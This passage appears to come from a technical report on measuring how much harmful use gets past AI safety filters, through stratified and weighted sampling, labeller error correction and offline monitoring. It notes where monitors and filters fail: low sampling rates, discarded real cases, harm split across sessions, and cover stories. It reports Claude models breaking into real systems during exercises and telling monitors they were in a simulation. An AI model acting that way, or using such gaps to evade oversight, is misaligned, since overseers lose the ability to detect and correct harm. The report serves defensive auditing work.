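Auditors can find more misses with the same number of labels by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Many missed exchanges probably scored just below the threshold for a flag. In stratified sampling, auditors divide the traffic into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. To estimate the total number of misses, they multiply the share of misses in each sample by the size of its group and add up the results.

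Suppose the auditors split their 10,000 labels evenly between the highest-scoring 1% of unflagged exchanges and all the others.

| Group | Exchanges | Labels | Misses found | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 99,900 | 5,000 | 25 | about 500 | about 700 |
| All others | 9,890,100 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | about 5,900 |

The audit now turns up 25 missed harmful uses, where a simple random sample would usually have turned up none or one. The best estimate is 500 misses in total, which means the filter caught an estimated 80% of harmful uses.

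The worst case is now worse, though, because the low-scoring 99% of traffic gets only 5,000 labels. Even if auditors find no harmful exchanges in that sample, the rule of three still allows about 5,900 misses. Together with the 500 misses near the threshold, that would mean the filter was catching only 24% of harmful exchanges. Better sampling near the threshold can't lower the 5,900 limit, because it comes entirely from the low-scoring traffic. To lower it to 500, the auditors would need to label about 59,000 low-scoring exchanges and find no harmful ones.

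Standard formulas for the margin of error can understate the uncertainty when a group has no hits, because they estimate it from the variation among the labels, and such a group has none. Applied to this audit, they give roughly 300 to 700 misses. If the low-scoring group contained 1,000 misses, the auditors would have a 60% chance of drawing none of them, and would then report 300 to 700 when the true number was about 1,500. A careful report gives the calculated interval and also, for every group without hits, the rule-of-three limit.

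Serious misuse can also easily end up in the low-scoring group, because a successful attack on the filter is a harmful request that scores below the threshold, and a good attack may score far below it. Auditors can reduce this problem by sorting exchanges with a separate detector that attackers have had no chance to test. They may need one anyway if the live filter has two stages, since most exchanges then have a score only from the first.

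The score used for sorting doesn't have to be accurate. Choi and colleagues sorted AI models' answers to exam questions by the models' own stated confidence, which was often badly exaggerated. They knew all the correct answers, so they could hide them and simulate an audit 5,000 times. The accuracy estimates showed almost no bias, because each audit drew answers at random within each group. A poor score makes the estimates less precise, since it puts errors and correct answers in the same groups.

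The accuracy of the estimate also depends on how auditors divide their labels among the groups. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, dividing 200 labels equally among the confidence groups gave estimates with a typical error of 4.56 percentage points. Dividing the same labels in proportion to group size reduced this to 2.46 points, close to the 2.41 points of the best possible division. Most answers were in a few large groups, so the equal division put too many labels in the small ones.

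That advice doesn't apply directly when harm is rare. In the invented service, auditors who divided their labels in proportion to group size would put 100 in the highest-scoring 1% and find half a miss there on average, no better than with simple random sampling. Neyman allocation instead assigns labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. If the low-scoring group held just 10 of the 500 misses, it would get nearly 60% of the labels under this method. The auditors don't know in advance how many misses that group holds, so they would have to start with a pilot sample and a guess.

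Auditors can make up for some of the missing labels by repeating the audit over time. If the invented service handles 10 million exchanges a day and the auditors repeat the stratified audit daily, they will have labelled 150,000 low-scoring exchanges after 30 days. If none of those is harmful, the upper limit on misses in that group falls to about 200 a day, and the auditors can conclude that the filter catches at least about 73% of harmful exchanges. But this works only if the filter, the policy and the attackers' methods stay much the same all month. Anthropic changed Fable 5's filters or rules about once a month between July and September 2026.

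### Giving each exchange its own probability

Auditors need not stop at two groups. They can give every exchange its own chance of selection, based on its score, and correct for the unequal chances afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with just two weights:

1. Give each unflagged exchange a weight. Here, the highest-scoring 1% get a weight of 100 and all others get 1. The weights add up to 19,880,100.
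2. Divide each weight by that total. The result, p, is the probability that a single draw picks this exchange. It is about one in 199,000 for a high-scoring exchange and one in 19.9 million for any other.
3. Make 10,000 draws and label the exchanges. About half will come from the highest-scoring 1%.
4. Count each harmful exchange as 1/(10,000 × p) misses. A high-scoring one counts as about 20 misses and a low-scoring one as about 1,990.
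5. Add up the results. If the sample contains 25 high-scoring misses and no others, the estimate is about 497.

With m for the number of draws, and Y equal to 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, the estimator is

Estimated misses = (1/m) × Σ (Y / p)

This is called an inverse-probability estimator. If every exchange has some chance of selection, the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated audits would be correct. If a company excludes a product or a language from the draw, the estimate does not cover misses there.

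The estimate from a single audit can still be far off. Finding one low-scoring harmful example would raise the estimate here from about 500 misses to about 2,500, and lower the estimated share of harm caught from 80% to 45%.

A low effective sample size is a common warning sign of such fragile estimates. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision for a typical quantity. It equals (Σa)² / Σa², where a = 1/p for each draw. The 10,000 draws above have an effective sample size of about 5,100. If the auditors raised the weight of high-scoring exchanges from 100 to 10,000, only about 98 draws would come from the remaining 99% of traffic, and the effective sample size would fall to about 100. Finding a single miss among those 98 draws would add roughly 100,000 misses to the estimate.

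Auditors need to track the number of misses they find as well as the effective sample size. A simple random sample of 10,000 has the maximum effective sample size, 10,000, but usually contains no misses.

A company often wants to know whether the number of misses has changed, for example after an update. The smallest change that an audit can reliably pick up is its minimum detectable change. For two separate weeks of daily audits, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real change, it is about

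0.76 × (daily margin of error / usual level)

With 25 hits a day, the daily margin of error is 39% of the estimate, so the minimum detectable change is about 30%. The auditors would probably notice if misses rose from 500 a day to 650. Simple random sampling yields half a hit a day, so misses would have to more than triple for the auditors to probably notice.

### Pinterest's daily audit

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates prevalence, which Pinterest defines as the share of a day's views that went to content violating a given policy. No AI company has published an equally detailed account of a comparable audit of its safety filters.

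Each day, Pinterest starts with all content that had at least one view and gives every item a weight:

Weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the chance of selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1 in production. The small constant ε gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. Items without a score, which are often new, get a substitute such as the day's median.

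The system has to draw its sample from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory. For each item, it picks a random number U between 0 and 1, calculates −log(U)/weight, and keeps the item only if the result is among the smallest so far. Heavily weighted items tend to have smaller results and are therefore more likely to be kept, so a single pass through the data produces a correctly weighted sample.

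A language model then labels the sampled items against the written policy, and people check some of its labels. Each label costs about 95% less than with human review, which makes a daily audit affordable. The labeling doesn't use the risk score. To estimate prevalence, the system divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability, adds up the results for the violating items, and divides that total by the same sum for all sampled items. Stricter enforcement thresholds therefore can't distort the measurement, though they can change what remains on the platform.

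Pinterest also stores how each sampled item's views break down by country, age of the content and part of the app, so analysts can estimate prevalence for any of these segments from one sample. An AI company could do the same with languages, products and subjects, although the estimate for a segment with only three harmful uses found would be very rough.

Over a year of production at Pinterest, weighting by both risk and views raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with weighting by views alone with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how precise the estimates are.

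Dobi and colleagues also published a simulation that anyone can repeat. It uses 300,000 invented items, 0.5% of which violate the policy, and an imperfect risk score. With 10,000 labels, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased the violating share of the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%.

Heavier weighting eventually made the estimates less precise. With γ at 2, the interval narrowed by about another 15%, but the effective sample size fell to 8% of the labels. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sample was violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1. The effective sample size had dropped to about 1% of the labels, and a few low-scoring items with huge weights determined each estimate. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest γ that yields enough violating items.

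They also tested what happens when the risk score gets worse, as it might when violators change their behavior. A severe deterioration left the average estimate within 0.3% of the truth but widened the interval by 63%. The effective sample size barely changed, so the only sign of the problem was the falling number of violating items. The accuracy of the average estimate is encouraging for AI companies, because attackers try to defeat their scores. But violations in the simulation were 100 times as common as misses are in the invented service. With so few misses, a worse score could easily leave an audit with no hits, and the interval would then be misleadingly narrow.

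Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy:

| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the best sensitivity despite having the fewest labels, because the areas differ in how common violations are and how well the risk score finds them. By the rough 1.96/√k rule, detecting changes this small requires some 500 to 900 violating items in each day's sample. The invented service finds only 25 in 5,000 labels, so finding 600 would take 120,000 labels, more than the 99,900 exchanges in its high-scoring group. An AI company with a filter against rare, severe misuse should not expect Pinterest's sensitivity, even if it copies the whole design.

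The detectable changes in the table are also best cases, because they assume that errors on different days are independent. Dobi and colleagues found that, in many policy areas, changes in the mix of topics and in how the labeller interprets the policy cause more day-to-day movement than sampling does, and extra labels don't reduce that movement. Labelling mistakes matter even more for rarer harms. In the invented service, a labeller who wrongly marked one harmless exchange in 20,000 as harmful would double the apparent number of misses in a simple random sample.

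### What YouTube and Meta publish

Larger platforms have published estimates from sampled views for years. Google's *Transparency Report* defines YouTube's violative view rate as the estimated proportion of video views in a quarter that are of videos that break the site's rules, excluding spam. Reviewers label a sample of viewed videos, and YouTube extrapolates the result to all views.

When YouTube first released the share of views that went to violating videos, it was 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000. Three years earlier it had been 0.63% to 0.72%, according to the NZ Herald. The newspaper also reported that YouTube would not disclose the total number of these views, which can be very large on a site that size even when the percentage is small.

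Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates prevalence separately for each type of violation. Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on its methods, explains that the company samples some types of violation more heavily in places where they are more likely, for example in Facebook groups. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) highlights three changes in the first half of 2026:

| Platform and type of violation | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
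|---|---|---|
| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Ranges this narrow require many labels. Even allowing for rounding, a simple random sample would need around 800,000 views to estimate that violent content accounts for between 0.20% and 0.21% of views on Facebook. Meta presumably needs fewer because it uses stratified sampling.

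Meta's samples often contain too few of the rarest violations to estimate their rate, so it publishes only an upper limit. It gives the example of a 0.04% limit for terrorist propaganda. By the rule of three, a random sample of 7,500 views with no violations would give that limit. The same limit would be of little use to the invented AI service, because 0.04% of its traffic is 4,000 exchanges, eight times the number it actually misses.

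These rates can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how well the platform detects violations. Meta attributes the increase in violent content to world events. YouTube reported a slight rise in its rate after it tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025, since videos that had been acceptable now counted as violations. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, apparently because Meta had changed the training and procedures for reviewers who label the samples.

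The published ranges cover only sampling error, so they don't account for such changes in labelling. YouTube says that its confidence intervals ignore the quality of its raters. A change in labelling may also explain part of the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but it had announced in March that it would also start using AI to measure prevalence in its next reports. To separate the two effects, Meta would need to label the same sample with both the old method and the new one.

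### Why views and exchanges are different units

Platforms count views because one post can reach nobody or a million people. Meta assumes that the harm from violating content is proportional to how often people see it. An AI model's answer usually has one reader, so an audit of a safety filter would count every exchange as one view. Pinterest's weights would then depend only on the risk score.

Misses are harder to find in AI exchanges than on a video platform. A violating video with a million views has a million chances of entering a sample of views, and a few popular items can account for much of a platform's problem, whereas a dangerous answer from an AI model has only one chance of being sampled. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of harm, as 499 missed requests for crude malware may matter less than one missed request for help with a biological weapon. An AI company could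 reasonably sample more heavily from subjects where a miss would be most serious, as Pinterest does with popular items. It would still have to divide by the selection probabilities afterwards, and it should report those subjects separately.

A view of a post is also easier to judge in isolation than an exchange with an AI model. Meta's reviewers look at the whole post even if the sampled view showed only part of it. Similarly, an audit of an AI model can sample single exchanges but let the labeller read the rest of the session, because an attacker may have split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. A harmful session with 40 exchanges has 40 chances of entering the sample, so any estimate of the number of harmful sessions has to correct for session length.

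Platforms also define "prevalence" differently from this report. A platform's figure includes only violations that people saw, meaning those that enforcement missed or caught too late. The equivalent for the invented service is its 500 misses divided by 10 million exchanges, or 0.005%. Prevalence as this report uses the term for AI filters also includes the 2,000 harmful exchanges that the filter caught, which brings it to 0.025%. Comparing Meta's 0.07% with that 0.025% would mean comparing what got past one system with everything that people attempted on the other.

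AI companies have one advantage over video platforms in measuring false negatives. A platform that removes a video before anyone watches it can't know how many views the video would have had, so it can't calculate what share of harmful views it prevented. A request to an AI model counts as one exchange whether or not the filter blocks it. The company can therefore estimate how many harmful exchanges it caught from a sample of flagged exchanges, and how many it missed from a sample of unflagged ones. The false negative rate is the number missed divided by the sum of the two.

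## Who decides whether the filter was wrong?

Every count in an audit depends on a labeller, the person or model that judges whether a sampled exchange breaks the policy. Labellers make mistakes too, and when harm is rare, the harmless exchanges they wrongly label as violations can easily outnumber the harmful ones the filter missed. Labellers also can't settle some questions from the text alone, such as what the user meant to do with the answer.

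### Experts, reviewers and language models

Pinterest ranks its labellers by how much it trusts them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) puts the experts who write the policy at the top, followed by trained specialists and then the experienced leads who supervise ordinary reviewers. Ordinary reviewers, language models and other classifiers are at the bottom. Specialists' time is expensive, so Pinterest has them build a gold set of items with trusted labels and scores the cheaper labellers against it.

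Dobi and colleagues give such scores for two policy areas, in percentage points above or below those of a single trained reviewer who is not a policy expert. Recall is the share of violating items that the labeller marks, and FPR is its false positive rate.

| Labeller | Recall, area A | FPR, area A | Recall, area B | FPR, area B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
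| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three language models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Only the three human reviewers caught more violations and raised fewer false alarms than the single reviewer in both areas. Gemini caught more violations but raised more false alarms, while GPT-5.4 missed more violations but raised fewer false alarms. Claude raised fewer false alarms than the single reviewer in one area and more in the other, so a company can't assume that a model tested on one policy will behave the same way on another.

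The instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. On adult content, Tian and colleagues gave GPT-5 one prompt that minimised false positives and another that balanced false positives against false negatives. The balanced prompt raised its recall by about 24 percentage points and its false positive rate by 17.

Pinterest still uses a language model for its daily audit, because it is far cheaper than human review and about 10 times faster than a majority vote of three reviewers. The model is also easier to correct, because rewriting a prompt takes minutes and retraining reviewers takes much longer. However, its behaviour can change without warning, for example when the vendor updates it, so Pinterest regularly retests it on an unchanged gold set.

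People and models also make different kinds of mistakes. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, gave both the same policy documents, one of them more than 300 lines long, and examined 91 cases where the human majority and the model majority disagreed. People often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, and failed to mark it as non-violent crime as well. They also reacted to alarming words, for example by marking a death threat that had no identifiable target. Models have trouble with technical text. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical answers, found that the most serious grading errors came at the boundary between background knowledge and usable detail. A long answer full of scientific terms may contain less usable detail than a short one with a few key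 numbers.

### What agreement between labellers shows

Companies often check labels by having two people judge the same items. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark in Arabic, two annotators sorted 500 prompts into harmful and harmless and agreed on 94.4% of them. Most of the prompts were harmful, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 69%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

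κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it was 0.82, which is high.

Correcting for chance agreement is essential when harm is rare. If two labellers each marked one exchange in 1,000 as harmful, completely at random, they would agree on 99.8% of exchanges, but their kappa would be zero. Readers of an audit report therefore learn almost nothing about the quality of its labels if it gives only raw agreement on live traffic.

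Agreement between graders also depends on the subject. Human graders for *BioDisclose* reached a kappa of 0.93 on a four-level scale of how much an answer discloses. For *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators rated cybersecurity tasks with both defensive and criminal uses. Pairs of annotators chose the same level only 52.5% of the time, though they were within one level of each other in 86.8% of comparisons. If the filter's threshold for blocking falls between two neighbouring levels, many of its "errors" on such tasks will depend on who labelled them.

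Clearer rules reduce disagreement, and language models seem to follow long rules more consistently than people do. When three people used Berlin and Swanda's policy document to label conversations for non-violent crime, they disagreed on 301 of every 1,000. Three models from different companies disagreed on 84. The gap was much smaller for hate speech, which is easier to define. People disagreed on 23 of every 1,000 conversations and models on about 14.

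Consistent labels can still be wrong. When Pinterest's labellers agree with each other but have low accuracy on the gold set, the company treats this as a sign that they have all misunderstood the policy in the same way.

### Correcting for the labeller's mistakes

If a company knows how often its labeller errs, it can correct the total without knowing which labels are wrong. Let r be the labeller's recall, f its false positive rate and π the true share of harmful exchanges. The labeller marks a share r of the harmful exchanges and a share f of the harmless ones:

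Measured rate = r × π + f × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it when language models grade other models' answers.

Suppose a labeller with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% marks 0.2% of a sample as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.2% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.11%. In a sample of 100,000 exchanges, that means:

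- About 111 exchanges are harmful, and the labeller marks 100 of them.
- About 99,889 are harmless, and the labeller wrongly marks another 100.
- Half of the 200 marks are wrong, and 11 harmful exchanges have no mark.

If f were 0.2%, the labeller would mark about 200 exchanges on average even if none were harmful. The corrected rate would then be zero, and the data would not show whether there was a small amount of harm or none.

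In practice, the company has to estimate f as well. If experts check 10,000 harmless exchanges and find that the labeller wrongly marked 10, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%. The corrected rate in the example could then be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.17%, before allowing for other uncertainty. With very little checking, the correction can produce impossible rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of recommendations for items that may not exist in a catalogue, one part of the correction for a film catalogue relied on only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

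Dobi and colleagues give an approximate formula for the uncertainty:

Var(π) ≈ [Var(measured rate) + π² × Var(r) + (1 − π)² × Var(f)] / (r − f)²

When π is tiny, the r term is close to zero and the f term counts in full. Pinterest therefore spends most of its checking budget on items that turn out harmless. It normally reports the uncorrected rate internally and applies the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

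The correction often saves no human labels. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models, with one model judging the other's exam answers. Only 6 pairs needed fewer human labels to estimate the judge's error rates than to check a random sample of the answers directly. The correction compares much worse when harm is rare. By their formula, correcting a labeller with r = 0.9 and f = 0.1% would take about 25 times as many expert labels as directly auditing the invented service's unflagged traffic, where one exchange in 20,000 is harmful.

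### A million labels in the low-scoring traffic

A cheap labeller is better used to choose what experts read. In the invented service, about 9.9 million unflagged exchanges have low filter scores. People labelled 5,000 of these and found no misses, but there could still be up to 5,900 among the 9.9 million. If the true number is 10, a language model that labels a random million of these exchanges will encounter about one miss and, at f = 0.1%, produce about 1,000 false alarms.

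Without a recheck, the company would conclude that this traffic contains about 10,000 misses. Experts can remove the false alarms by rereading the 1,000 exchanges the model marked instead of all one million. They need to be very accurate, because wrongly confirming 1% of the false alarms would add 10 false misses to the one real miss. That accuracy is hard to reach, since Dobi and colleagues report that labellers' false positives are usually borderline cases.

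If the experts confirm nothing, the upper limit on misses in the low-scoring traffic depends on the model's recall:

| Labeller's recall on low-scoring harm | Most misses compatible with finding none |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 33 |
| 10% | about 300 |
| 0% | no useful limit |

Even a labeller that finds only one in ten harmful exchanges would lower the limit from 5,900 to 300. But a new kind of attack could get past the labeller every time, in which case the million labels would provide no evidence about it.

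Experts can't easily rule this out by reading exchanges that the model passed. If they read 10,000 and find nothing harmful, there could still be up to 300 misses per million by the rule of three. The low limits in the table therefore depend on an assumption about recall that the company can test on known attacks but hardly at all on unknown ones.

### Why the error rates must come from the same traffic

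A labeller's error rates change with the material, just as a filter's do, so values of r and f taken from a benchmark or last year's validation may not apply. Flagged exchanges are a convenient source of harmful examples, but an automated system has already recognised them, so a labeller's recall on them is probably higher than its recall on the harmful exchanges the filter missed.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. Fiedler used Mistral Large to judge two smaller models' answers to biology questions. The difference r − f, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models made the less accurate one look better, with apparently high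 confidence. An AI company could make the same mistake when comparing misses before and after a model update, because the new model's answers may be harder to judge.

The safest method is to draw the validation sample at random from the traffic under audit, with known probabilities, and have experts label it. Dobi and colleagues do this and weight the results as in the audit itself. For a filter against rare misuse, f is then fairly easy to estimate, but r remains uncertain. The stratified audit of the invented service found 25 misses. If the model had recognised 22 of them, its recall would be 88%, with a 95% interval from about 70% to 96%. This estimate would apply only to misses close to the filter's threshold.

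An error-rate estimate cannot be corrected if the labeller marks no errors. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The check looked only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. A language model also graded the conversations and often identified problems, but its form had only three categories. It filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice", and the automated check never read the notes. A labelling form for safety audits therefore needs a category for harm that nobody anticipated, and someone has to read what labellers enter there.

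### What the text doesn't show

Even a perfect labeller can't always tell from the text alone whether a filter was right to block a dual-use request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which the company's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can support vaccine development but can also make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic became more suspicious because the work was to take place at a military research institute. It banned the accounts involved, partly for evading its regional restrictions, but wrote that it was not claiming the researchers in its biology cases intended harm.

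The block was correct under Anthropic's policy. Under the user-based count, nobody outside the project can tell whether it was a false positive. Anthropic points out that some people inside may not know either, and gives the example of the Soviet Biopreparat programme, where most scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

Berlin and Swanda use two labels for what can be judged from the conversation. One records whether the user visibly tries to cause or obtain harm, and the other records whether harmful material appears. If a user asks for a defamatory message and the model refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a user innocently asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread, the conversation may have harmful content without harmful intent. The intent label covers only what the user reveals, so an attacker with a plausible cover story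 will get the same label as a genuine researcher.

For dangerous technical knowledge, content seems a better basis than intent for counting misses, because a usable weapon recipe is dangerous whoever requested it. Intent matters more for judging wrong blocks and deciding what to do about an account. Labellers should also be able to answer "can't tell". In the audit of 400 flagged exchanges from the invented service, reviewers judged 320 harmless. If 60 of those were undecidable, the false discovery rate would be between 65% and 80%, and the company should publish that range.

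Reviewers can resolve some doubtful cases by looking at the whole account. Anthropic found weapons developers who had split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose. It also describes a Russian procurement operation whose requests for quotes and supplier lists seemed "individually mundane". A network of dating apps used Claude to impersonate real people, but its instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

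Information about an account can also mislead labellers. One account in the biology investigation belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so one customer's project was little evidence of what the others were doing. A group developing a drone swarm used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Marking every exchange from those accounts as harmful would greatly inflate the number of misses. An audit can avoid this by counting harmful exchanges, judged with the account's history available, separately from accounts engaged in misuse.

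### The missing answer after a block

When the filter blocks a request before the model responds, the labeller has no answer to judge. An unflagged exchange usually has both a request and an answer. The seven safety benchmarks that Hu merged also differ in what they label. BeaverTails labels requests together with answers, while XSTest labels requests alone.

The false negative rate depends on whether we count harmful requests or harmful answers. The invented filter caught 2,000 harmful requests and missed 500, so it missed 20% of them. But the main model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Suppose it would have refused 1,000 of them, and that it gave harmful answers to all 500 requests the filter missed. The filter then prevented 1,000 of 1,500 harmful answers, so its false negative rate by answers is 33%.

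Without information about the missing answers, the company can only calculate upper and lower limits for the error rate. Choi and colleagues do this for unchecked outputs by counting them all first as wrong and then as right. If none of the 2,000 blocked requests would have produced a harmful answer, the filter prevented no harmful answers and its false negative rate by answers is 100%. If all of them would have, the rate is 20%.

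Generating the missing answers internally narrows this range, but the method has limits. The model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, so engineers need several attempts for each request. They also can't know how the conversation would have continued, and an attacker would probably have rephrased after a refusal. In a long hacking session, later steps also depend on how the target computer responds. If the filter sent the request to a weaker model, the logged answer shows only what that model could do. The company also has to store and protect any dangerous answers it generates.

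### When the filter and the labeller make the same mistakes

A labeller is most useful when it recognises the harmful exchanges that the filter missed. This becomes less likely if both are language models with similar training. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for shared mistakes that also applies here. If the filter misses a share p₁ of harmful exchanges, the labeller misses a share p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

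Share missed by both = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The invented filter misses 20% of harmful exchanges. If the labeller misses 10%, the number of the filter's 500 misses that it finds depends on the correlation:

| Correlation of errors | Harmful exchanges missed by both | Filter's misses that the labeller finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.26 | 128 | 372 |
| 0.36 | 158 | 342 |
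| 0.67 (the maximum here) | 250 | 250 |

Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activations as they classified true and false statements. The correlations may be different for safety labels. If the correlation were 0.36, a company that relied on the labeller's overall recall of 90% would estimate 380 misses when there were 500.

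Choosing a labeller from another family helps less than halving the labeller's own miss rate. In the table, changing families reveals 30 more misses, whereas halving the miss rate at a correlation of 0.36 would reveal about 55 more. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to only 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, the share rose slightly.

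Better models may also share more mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge. Adding more judges therefore has limited benefit. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

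A shared policy text can create the same problem even when the models are unrelated. Berlin and Swanda generate classification prompts, labelling guidelines and tests from a single document for each category, which keeps them consistent but copies any gap in the document into all of them. They look for gaps by having models from different vendors apply the document and examining where the models disagree. This can't reveal a type of harm that the document omits and every model lets through.

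A company can look for such gaps by giving experts a small random sample of exchanges, without showing them the policy, and asking whether each answer would have helped someone cause serious harm. The experts should not see the earlier verdicts. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automated judge's decision, and the paper acknowledges that this pulls people towards agreeing with it. Experts who recheck only the exchanges that a model flagged face the same pressure, so auditors should mix in some that it passed.

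## How can a company find the harms its filter missed?

A random audit can estimate how many harmful exchanges got past the filter, but it finds few of them. To find more, companies search where they expect harm, for example in stored conversations, among suspicious accounts or in the traces of real attacks. Engineers can use these cases to retrain the filter. But each search finds only some of the harmful exchanges the filter missed, and nobody knows what fraction, so its count is a lower bound.

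### Checking stored conversations

Offline monitoring means checking exchanges after the user has received the answer. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that offline classifiers can outperform the live filter because they don't face the same limits on speed and computing power. They can therefore recognize some attacks that got past it.

The most detailed public account of such a system is in Anthropic's Risk Report of August 14, 2026, which covers the company's monitoring of its own internal use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, one monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that comes through the programming interface and involves tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. One case found at a sampling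 rate of 0.2% represents about 500 similar ones, so a raw count of the cases found far understates the total.

A second stage then removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), this stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but it has twice discarded most of the real cases too.

These losses multiply. Suppose the invented service, whose filter misses 500 harmful exchanges, had a similar system:

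- The monitor reads a random 25% of the traffic, which includes 125 of the misses.
- It recognizes 80% of those, or 100.
- The second stage keeps half, so reviewers confirm 50.

The company would know of a tenth of the harms its filter missed. It could correct exactly for the sampling rate, but could estimate the other two losses only from attacks it already knows about.

The text a monitor reads can also mislead it. In 2026 several Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic (2026) tested new offline monitors on the records and found that they would have missed the incident that most worried the company. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this claim. A user with a good cover story might mislead a monitor in the same way.

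### Following accounts, tips and damage

Account-level investigators look at everything an account has done and at other accounts connected to it. They can find stolen accounts and harm that someone has split into innocent-looking requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several attacks on its customers through hijacked accounts or access keys only by comparing many requests over time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes account-level investigation as a safety net for harms that the company's standard detection misses.

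The number of cases a company finds depends heavily on how hard it looks. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts they knew enough about to classify in detail, so even the number Anthropic found was higher. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second, and they accept that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. Such a system could make the number of known cases jump even if misuse does not increase.

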